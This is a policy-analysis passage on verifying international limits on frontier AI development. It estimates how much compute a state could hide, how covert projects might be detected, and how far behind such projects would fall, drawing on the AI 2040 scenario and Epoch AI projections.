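*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on frontier research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects. Scher also expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

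Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set them up within a year. Scher's model is the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests that offers of asylum should also cover the informant's family, which could matter a great deal in a state that punishes relatives.

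*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds two measures. Employees could confidentially read some of what their employer told inspectors and check it for false statements. Inspectors could also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to stop them from talking. Both measures work best at companies that inspectors already know about. The staff of a secret site would not be on any list of people to meet, and a state could limit the project to a small, closely watched group.

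Interviews could catch people who do not intend to reveal anything, because a group may struggle to keep a false story consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Lie detectors would add little at present, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their personnel.

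Inspectors could also look for researchers who disappear from public view. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. A project with as many contributors as GPT-4 or Gemini would need the equivalent of 6% to 25% of those 5,000 people, and their absence would be hard to miss if they all came from leading companies.

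A state could avoid this by recruiting less prominent engineers or leaving well-known researchers in their public jobs while they advised the project. According to the draft treaty, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tracking all of them would be much harder. A legal ban would probably discourage many from taking part. Scher informally guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. But a government running its own covert project could protect its researchers from prosecution.

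AI may soon reduce the number of researchers a covert project needs. Scher warns that once AI systems can do most AI research, such a project will need compute but few human experts. It would still need technicians, guards and people in charge. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood other channels with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. AI could also make those sources harder to recruit, since counterintelligence services may use it to predict where foreign case officers will operate.

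### When the hidden force did not exist

In the late 1950s, the United States greatly overestimated Soviet missile strength. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence thought the country could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the country to rule out undiscovered bases. By September 1961, satellite images and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had led analysts to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

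The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the supposed missile gap had helped create political support for a larger force. Estimates of hidden chips could have a similar effect. The top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 1.6 million H100e, about 2.4 times its median, so a government that planned for the worst case might build to match chips that did not exist. If it had an agreement with its rival, it might decide that the rival was cheating and withdraw.

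Human sources can make this error worse. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States relied on an informant known as Curveball, who said that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted he had made this up. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but it did much of this in secret and without adequate records, so it could not prove they were gone. A state that scrapped old accelerators without inspectors present could face the same suspicion. Baker proposes having inspectors watch the destruction of chips.

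## The AI 2040 model of a covert project

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, released the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026 to argue for a US-China agreement to slow AI development. The scenario includes a model of how many chips a state could hide from inspectors and how far it would get with them. *AI 2040* estimates that China could hide around 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75% of the world's AI compute, and that a covert project would probably need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field.

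These figures are structured judgements by people who advocate such a deal, not measurements. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, mentions the researchers' differing intuitions about covert projects and describes their remaining uncertainty as substantial.

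### The agreement that one side breaks

In the AI 2040 scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if governments did nothing. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes what happens next. First, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases. Within a year, inspectors account for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e. Both countries stop all new training runs but keep using their existing models, and they fit each other's data centres with devices that would reveal any training. Research resumes in 2030, in public and under inspection.

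Inspectors cannot trace about 1% of the compute sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of it in data centres. To find the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

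A state that planned to cheat would start earlier. The key estimate in the scenario's supplement on covert projects, quoted by a reader discussing the follow-up post, assumes that China competently diverts chips during the year before the deal and that the United States competently traces them. Under those conditions, the 80% interval for what China could collect without the US getting "unambiguous evidence of violation" is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute.

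Gaps in the records would help China, because a diverted chip could look much like one that had been smuggled or scrapped. But China would have only a year to collect 1.5 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. On the slower of the two growth paths considered earlier, the world's chipmakers would add 88 million H100e in 2028. If Chinese customers received 5% of that, or 4.4 million, China would have to divert about a third of their share or remove chips from data centres already in use.

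### Half a million, 1.5 million or 1.5%

The published figures for the hidden stock differ by a factor of six, partly because they describe different things. The table converts them using a world stock of 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, a figure one of the authors gave in a reply to a reader.

| What the figure describes | Share of world compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the branch of the scenario where China cheats | 0.25% | 500,000 |
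| Compute still untraced after the satellite search | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Median estimate of what China could divert, before any detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| 80% interval for what China could divert | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
| Most that each side thinks the other is hiding, end of 2029 | 1% | 2 million |
| Scott Alexander's summary | 1.5% | 3 million |

The declaration threshold implies a larger world stock. If 2,800 H100e is 0.001% of the total, the total is 280 million H100e. This figure may refer to a later date in 2029. Using it would reduce the median from 0.75% to 0.54%.

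The highest figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. He says inspectors could track 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% untracked. That share is just above the top of the 80% interval, so it makes more sense as a cautious upper estimate than a central one. The 1.5% figure is easy to confuse with the median of 1.5 million H100e, which is half as much compute.

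Alexander adds that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. This doesn't follow, because 1.5% of the world's compute would be a far larger share of China's. If China owned 5% of the 200 million H100e, it would have 10 million, and hiding 1.5% of those would give the covert project only 150,000. Hiding 3 million would conceal 30% of China's chips, and hiding the median amount would conceal 15%. Inspectors should notice a 15% gap in one country's records much more easily than a 0.75% gap in the world's, which is a reason to doubt the upper half of the interval.

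The cheating branch's 500,000 H100e is a third of the median and well inside the interval. AI 2040 may use a lower number because the median does not account for detection, or because a story needs only one plausible case. It describes a covert Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric dam. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, the computing equipment for 500,000 H100e would need about 220 MW. That is about twice the power of the largest concealed site that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out. With today's Ascend chips, the same computing capacity would need more than a gigawatt.

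### Staying hidden after the deal begins

AI 2040 models later detection separately from the number of chips diverted. It estimates that a covert project has about a 10% chance of developing AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being discovered. It puts the chance that the deal itself will collapse or weaken badly by then at around 50%.

The 10% combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of advancing fast enough. The chance of staying hidden falls with each additional year and site. If detection alone explained the 10%, the US would need about a 19% chance of discovering the project each year from 2029 to 2039. The yearly chance in AI 2040's model is presumably lower, because some projects would stay hidden but advance too slowly. Even at 19% a year, the project would have a 66% chance of still being secret at the end of 2030. Inspections that make a decade of secrecy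 unlikely may therefore fail to uncover a hidden stock of accelerators in the first two years.

A government could also suspect cheating for years without unambiguous evidence, as happened with several of the secret weapons programmes. To make cheating easier to detect, the AI Futures Project wants faster work on lie detectors and on AI systems that can audit a computer's use without exposing private data. It acknowledges that lie detectors have downsides and says developers should work on them openly, so that no single government or company controls them.

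### How slowly a small project would advance

AI 2040 forecasts that a covert project would be slow because AI research needs a lot of compute. Researchers need chips to run experiments and, once AI systems can do research, to run those systems too. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI, would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

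Without any deal, the scenario allows about a year between AI that can fully automate coding and superintelligence. To see what less compute would do to that year, suppose that each further tenfold cut has the same effect as the first:

**slowdown = 6 ^ log₁₀(leading laboratory's compute ÷ covert project's compute)**

One author said that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. By this formula it would be 14 times slower, so the explosion would take 14 years. Alexander similarly wrote in his summary that the hidden chips would need "somewhere north of a decade". Replacing the 6 with the ends of the authors' interval gives a range of 6 to 22 years.

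The factor of 30 could refer to either of two comparisons. A laboratory with 45 million H100e (22.5% of the world stock) would have 30 times as much compute as a project with the median 1.5 million. A laboratory with 15 million (7.5%) would have 30 times as much as the project with 500,000 in the cheating branch. The table shows how long the explosion would take in each case, using the central value of 6.

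| Hidden stock | Against a laboratory with 15 million H100e | Against a laboratory with 45 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 14 years | 33 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 6 years | 14 years |
| 3 million H100e | 3.5 years | 8 years |

The median stock therefore gives 14 years or 6, depending on the size of the laboratory. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had an average of about 6% of compute each, which is closer to the smaller laboratory's share. Compute may become more concentrated by 2029, but the claim of more than a decade is less certain than it seems.

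The conclusion for 2030 is firmer. Even the fastest project in the table, which starts in January 2029 with AI that can already automate coding, would not reach superintelligence until mid-2032. If the 6 were 3.5, that project would take 2.4 years and finish in 2031. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before anyone has AI that can automate coding, so a covert project would have further to go.

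A covert project could still change the balance without reaching superintelligence, because its rivals would be holding back. During the pause in 2029, it might be the only project training new models. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates that going from automated coding to AI capable of taking over would take about six years under the agreement. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. That fits a covert project that needs 14 years to make the same progress, but one that needed six would roughly keep up. The public projects also stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and wait about five years before going further, which would give a slower project time to catch up.

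### The assumptions that carry the result

One AI 2040 author told a reader that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into the intelligence explosion, for instance after AI had automated coding. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo is right, a deal in 2029 has about a 50% chance of coming too late for the model's assumption to hold.

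The model also assumes that little useful knowledge reaches the covert project. If leaked algorithms let it do three times as much research with each chip, a 30-fold disadvantage in compute would act like a 10-fold one, and the explosion would take 6 years instead of 14. The project could also steal the weights of a leading model (the numbers that store what it has learned) or train its own model on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. The AI Futures Project lists both risks among the questions that need more research. In the scenario, governments become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent such theft; otherwise they would keep the training pause in place.

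The estimate of the hidden stock assumes American competence. If inspectors did badly enough for China to hide 3 million H100e, twice the median, the 14 years against the larger laboratory would fall to 8. More than a year of preparation could have a similar effect because China could collect more chips, although the oldest would be less efficient and more people would have time to notice.

Growth in visible compute affects the covert project's relative position but not its speed. In the scenario, the world stock reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, so 1.5 million hidden H100e would shrink from 0.75% of the total to 0.0025%. This requires an economic boom, with growth of about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis, an economic commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that growth like this is realistic. If compute instead grew 1.5-fold a year from 2029, the world would have about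 1.5 billion H100e after five years, and the hidden stock would be 0.1% of it. The public projects would still have far more compute, but the hidden share would be 40 times as large as in the scenario.

Chip failures would slow the cheating state's project. One reader suggested that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If half the chips failed every five years and the project could not replace them, 1.5 million H100e would fall to 750,000 after five years and 375,000 after ten. A project that needed 14 years with a constant stock of chips would then take much longer, and might never finish.

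### Could the hidden chips already be enough?

Some readers think that 1.5 million H100e is already too many. One commenter on the follow-up post calculated that they could perform 1.5 million to 6 million petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations), and that a human brain needs about one. By this estimate, the project could run a brain-like AI at 100 times human speed for three months, giving it 25 years of experience, and then train thousands of copies in different specialities.

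The AI Futures Project's side replied that this is a reason to restrict algorithms rather than compute, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. They added that the figure of 1.5 million H100e does not yet account for detection. In another discussion, a defender of the model argued that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

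The brain comparison does not show that anyone knows how to build such an AI, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. But the defence relies on nobody finding the right algorithm. If somebody did, the hidden accelerators could be more than enough, and the calculation based on today's research methods would no longer apply.

In the launch discussion, one critic of the plan predicted that researchers would probably find a far more efficient learning algorithm and publish it, and wanted legal limits on sharing AI research. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks, but it was open to stricter measures if they had enough political support. Another participant pointed out that if inspectors from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and could use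 it in secret.

The opposing view is that algorithms are hard to improve without large computers. A commenter who largely agreed with the plan estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a covert project could not easily rediscover banned methods, because it would lack the chips for the experiments. The AI Futures Project considers the question unresolved. It suggests encouraging research on algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would help public projects but not small hidden ones. If restricting large experiments did little to slow software progress, it says, governments might have to limit total compute instead.

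### When visible compute shrinks

Limiting total compute would make each hidden chip matter more. One supporter of such limits thinks tight restrictions on the chip supply could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving. A more drastic version would dismantle the supply chain. In a discussion of that idea, one participant said a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A but might gain a real advantage in a world that had stopped making chips. If the visible stock fell to a million H100e, 100,000 hidden ones would equal a tenth of it.

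Another reader replied that countries willing to destroy their own chipmaking machines would also be willing to bomb a covert project, and guessed that spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding one.

The plan to keep expanding visible compute has a different weakness. If the deal collapsed, its members could quickly turn a huge stock of chips to unrestricted AI research, a danger the AI researcher Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder. AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. As Hamamoto describes it, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could reach them. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its chips abroad rather than let its rival seize them.

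That arrangement would protect against a sudden race with the visible chips, but hidden chips would survive it. A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e, negligible beside 60 billion, could become a large share of what remained, and a rival that had hidden nothing would have no equivalent. This is more than a remote possibility, since AI 2040 gives the deal about even odds of failing by 2040.

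## What hidden chips could train, against the largest runs expected by 2030

A state with a million hidden H100e could complete a training run of about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is seven times the largest known run, but less than 1% of the largest run that current projections imply for the start of 2030. If those projections are right, the leading companies will have passed that run more than three years before then. Yet in a month, the same chips could exceed even the highest limit on training that researchers have proposed for international agreements.

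### How large the biggest run of 2030 could be

Most projections extrapolate from the growth of past training runs. Developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4- to 6-fold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest existing ones. If the baseline is Grok 4, that means 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The median case in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes 4.6-fold annual growth and a training cluster worth $200 billion by 2030. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 gives 4.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 projection of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is still widely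 quoted. The difference between the old and new figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

Completing a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would take 146 million H100e at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. That is nearly half the world stock at the end of 2029 on the slower of the two growth paths considered earlier. With 8-bit precision and nine months, 27 million would be enough.

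One site might have that many chips by then. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The largest site's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, although Epoch AI finds that errors in its data could put the true rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year after Hyperion, the largest site would have 40 million H100e at the start of 2030. At 2.5-fold a year, the longer-run rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it would have 23 million.

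Power would be a serious obstacle. At the efficiencies Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 27 million H100e would need 5 to 12 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates from past trends that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI (2026) expects the largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, to reach only about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Companies could split a run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. According to The Decoder, the 2024 study estimated that a run could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single location, or 2 to 45 if spread over several regions.

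A government could remove some of these obstacles. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that if the United States pooled its companies' chips and spent as large a share of its economy as it did on the Apollo programme, it could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. The project would use 27 million H100e and 7.4 gigawatts. They describe what is physically possible and do not predict that it will happen.

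Money may slow the growth sooner than power does. At the Omaha site's cost per megawatt, 5 to 12 gigawatts would cost roughly $200 billion to $450 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They had 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years and little room to increase their share. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already near $1 trillion.

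Epoch AI thinks developers may also struggle to find enough data for runs of this size, but expects synthetic data and images, audio and video to make up the shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could not finish efficiently in three months with 2024 technology, because the chips would spend too much time moving data. The central projection is 25 times that size, so it depends on better hardware or longer runs. None of the hidden stocks considered here is large enough to reach this limit in three months.

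Companies may also choose to train smaller models than their chips allow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is three times the compute of GPT-4, from 2023, but only a sixth of what xAI used for Grok 3 six months before GPT-5. OpenAI probably used more on its own previous flagship, GPT-4.5. Outsiders have had little data on closed models since early 2025, so nobody can say with confidence whether the largest runs are still growing 5-fold a year.

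### Hidden stocks against the projected run

The comparison below takes 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP as the largest run at the start of 2030 and 4.6-fold as the yearly growth. The lag is the time since the leading companies would have reached the size of the hidden run:

**lag in years = log(2030 run ÷ hidden run) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

The largest run expected by 2030 is 146 times as large as a 100-day run on a million H100e, which would put a rival with that many chips 3.3 years behind. Under the 2024 projection, with 5-fold annual growth, the same rival would be 2.5 years behind and would need 58 million H100e to match the leader in 100 days. All the runs in the table use 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

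| Hidden stock | FLOP in 100 days | Share of 2030 run | Lag | FLOP in one year | Share of 2030 run | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.07% | 4.8 years | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.2% | 3.9 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 0.3% | 3.7 years | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.2% | 2.9 years |
| 1 million H100e | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.7% | 3.3 years | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 2.5% | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.0% | 3.0 years | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.7% | 2.2 years |

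The lag depends little on the size of the stock. Hiding 15 times as many chips shortens it by less than two years, because the frontier grows 15-fold in about 21 months. The wide disagreement over how many chips a state could hide therefore matters less in an open race than it might seem. These lags measure only compute, so a hidden project that is three years behind in compute need not have models that are three years behind.

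Training for a year instead of 100 days cuts the lag by about ten months for every stock. Companies rarely train for that long. Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms and finish first. A covert project that could not obtain new chips would have less reason to wait for them, but its methods might still become outdated during the run.

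Eight-bit arithmetic would at most double the size of the hidden run and cut the lag by another five months. A million H100e running for a full year at double speed would reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 5% of the projected run, and the lag would be two years. This is close to the best case for a stock of that size.

The answer changes more if the largest training runs grow more slowly. The next table varies the growth rate from Grok 4 in July 2025 to the start of 2030 and keeps the hidden stock at a million H100e running for 100 days.

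| Yearly growth | Largest run at the start of 2030 | H100e needed to do it in 100 days | Hidden run as a share of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 9 million | 11% | 2.4 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 75 million | 1.3% | 3.1 years |
| 4.6-fold | 5 × 10²⁹ | 146 million | 0.7% | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 460 million | 0.2% | 3.4 years |

If training runs grew only as fast as chip shipments, 2.5-fold a year, the hidden run would be 11% of the largest one instead of 0.7%. The lag would fall by less than a year, because the largest runs would take longer to grow by any given multiple. At 6-fold growth, finishing the largest run in 100 days would take more chips than the whole world would have if shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, so the 6-fold row is probably too high unless runs become much longer.

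Epoch AI's conservative case from 2025, in which spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030, already looks too low. Epoch AI now puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has about half the computing power of Colossus 2, at $35 billion, though this may include buildings as well as computing hardware. Compute spending is still growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. The 2.5-fold row is therefore more plausible if companies use their chips for other things than if they face a shortage.

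### Chips for experiments

A covert project could not put all its chips into one final run from the first day. Berg and Ho point out that developers scaling up need time for experiments and "derisking runs" (smaller runs that test whether a design will work), even when chips are plentiful. They give no figure for the share of compute this work requires.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the final training run can be a small part of a company's total compute. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024, enough for 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 5% of that. The rest of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, other models and serving hundreds of millions of users. A covert project would have no customers, so it could use a much larger share of its compute for training.

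If half the hidden chips ran experiments throughout, the final run would be half as large and the lag would grow by about five months. If four-fifths did, the lag would grow by about a year. The project could instead use every chip for experiments first and then every chip for the final run, which would delay the run without shrinking it. A project that began in January 2029 could spend eight months on experiments and still finish a 100-day run before 2030.

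### The cost of spreading a run over many sites

The figures so far assume that the hidden chips work as well together as they would in one building. To avoid detection, a state would more likely divide a million H100e among many sites. Low-bandwidth training makes it possible to train a model across those sites, though less efficiently.

In ordinary training, many copies of a model each process a different batch of data, then combine their results before the next step. Combining them requires a lot of communication. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, over home internet connections, one step for a 671-billion-parameter model would take eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years.

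The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps on its own data. It then sends out only the total change:

**change at one site = weights after the local steps − weights at the start**

The system averages the changes from all sites, updates the shared model and sends it back for another round. With 500 local steps per round, the sites communicate 500 times less often than if they synchronized after every step. Developers can also compress the changes by storing each number less precisely or sending only the largest ones. They can send one part of the model while the chips continue training the rest.

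The method loses efficiency because the copies drift apart between rounds. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a standard text test with up to eight copies. Epoch AI draws on a later study and finds that going from one site to eight costs as much quality as cutting the training compute 1.5-fold. The two findings are compatible, because such a cut makes only a small difference to a model's test score. Epoch AI then extrapolates to a 6-fold loss at 10,000 sites. Both of its numbers fit a simple rule:

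**compute needed, relative to one site ≈ (number of sites)^0.195**

By this rule, training across 44 sites would take 2.1 times as much compute as training at one site for the same result, and training across 119 sites would take 2.5 times as much. A million H100e would fill 44 sites of 10 MW each with 2028 chips, or 119 with 2026 chips. This extra compute requirement would add six to seven months to the lag, about as much as halving the stock.

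The rule is an extrapolation from small experiments, and nobody has tested it near this scale. The largest runs completed over the internet by the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's compute or less. One of these runs trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. Its sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes combining their work. The finished model scored about as well as a conventionally trained model that used similar compute, which suggests that the loss from training across separate sites was modest.

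Progress continued in 2026. Rahman reports that the training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version designed to keep training when some of the hardware fails, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) looks for better ways to combine the copies. After the efficiency loss, a million H100e spread over 44 sites would achieve 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A run of that size would still be more than 2,000 times the size of the largest demonstrations of 2025.

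Epoch AI nonetheless considers internet training technically feasible at frontier scale. It doubts that such projects will reach the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies cannot gather enough chips. The compute used in their runs has grown about 20-fold a year, but even Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A state with a large hidden stock of chips would not have that problem.

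Large companies face fewer difficulties than volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across a company's own large clusters from community projects over the internet. A state's sites would fall between the two. Epoch AI describes training across several campuses as uncommon even for companies, and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

Setting chips aside for experiments and dispersing the rest would together shrink the hidden run considerably. If half of a million H100e ran experiments and the rest trained one model across 44 sites with the 2.1-fold loss, the project would do the equivalent of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 100 days, which would put it 4.2 years behind the projected frontier. In a year it would reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and be 3.4 years behind.

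### Against the ceilings proposed for agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would strictly cap the size of training runs. The draft treaty that Scher co-wrote has the lowest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, and would also require monitoring of runs above 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both propose 10²⁷, with licences required for runs above 10²⁵.

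The two lower ceilings would forbid models that companies trained years ago, since GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest ceiling is twice the compute used in Grok 4's training run. The table shows the compute a hidden stock could supply in a 100-day run, as a multiple of each ceiling. The last column allows for experiments and for the loss from spreading the work across 44 sites.

| Ceiling | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e | 1 million H100e, after both deductions |
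|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 340 times | 3,400 times | 820 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 times | 340 times | 82 times |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.3 times | 3.4 times | 0.8 times |

A stock of 100,000 H100e, which would be almost five years behind in an open race, could exceed the lowest ceiling by a factor of several hundred. Even a million H100e would reach only 3.4 times the highest ceiling in 100 days under good conditions. After the deductions, it would fall just short of that ceiling in 100 days and reach three times the ceiling in a full year. A low ceiling therefore gives a hidden stock of a given size a larger advantage over what others are allowed to train, and inspectors would have to find much smaller stocks to enforce it.

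Two of the proposals also limit how fast a system may compute. *A Narrow Path* sets the limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, equal to roughly 5,000 to 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10²⁰, equal to roughly 50,000 to 100,000. The lower figure in each range applies if inspectors count 8-bit operations, and the higher if they count 16-bit operations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a run would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, even if the chips never waited for data. Such a limit gives inspectors more time to notice a violation at a site they monitor, but it doesn't help with chips they haven't found.

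A covert training run could exceed an agreement's ceiling and still be smaller than runs completed before the agreement. If the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year until an agreement began in January 2029, it would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP. A covert project that trained on a million H100e in one building for a year would use about an eighth as much compute as a model its rivals already had. If the agreement began at the end of 2026 instead, the largest existing run on the same trend would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the covert run would be 2.5 times as large.

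## Whether hidden capacity would change the balance of capability

A hidden stock of a million H100e would change little in an open race. Adding it to China's existing compute would bring its models about three to six weeks closer to the American frontier. The same chips could matter much more under an agreement, especially one that had frozen or dismantled the visible chips. Their effect would also depend on whether the owner used them to train a new model, to run copies of an existing one or to automate AI research.

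### How far behind less compute puts a developer

Some developers already have far less compute than the leaders, but their models are only months behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

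The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a related measure because many of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. For cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

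The size of the lag depends on how it is measured. The four-month average corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a large jump, a follower can be many points behind a model that is only a few months old. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap for open models, by almost a factor of two according to the forum analysis *How far behind are open models*. Some private tests, however, may exaggerate the gap by using poorly hosted copies of the models.

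If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a delay of 18 months. Chinese models are less than nine months behind, so their developers must make up much of the difference in other ways. This comparison is rough, because Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger than MiniMax and Zhipu, and we cannot infer the size of a company's training runs from its spending.

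### Why better algorithms help both sides

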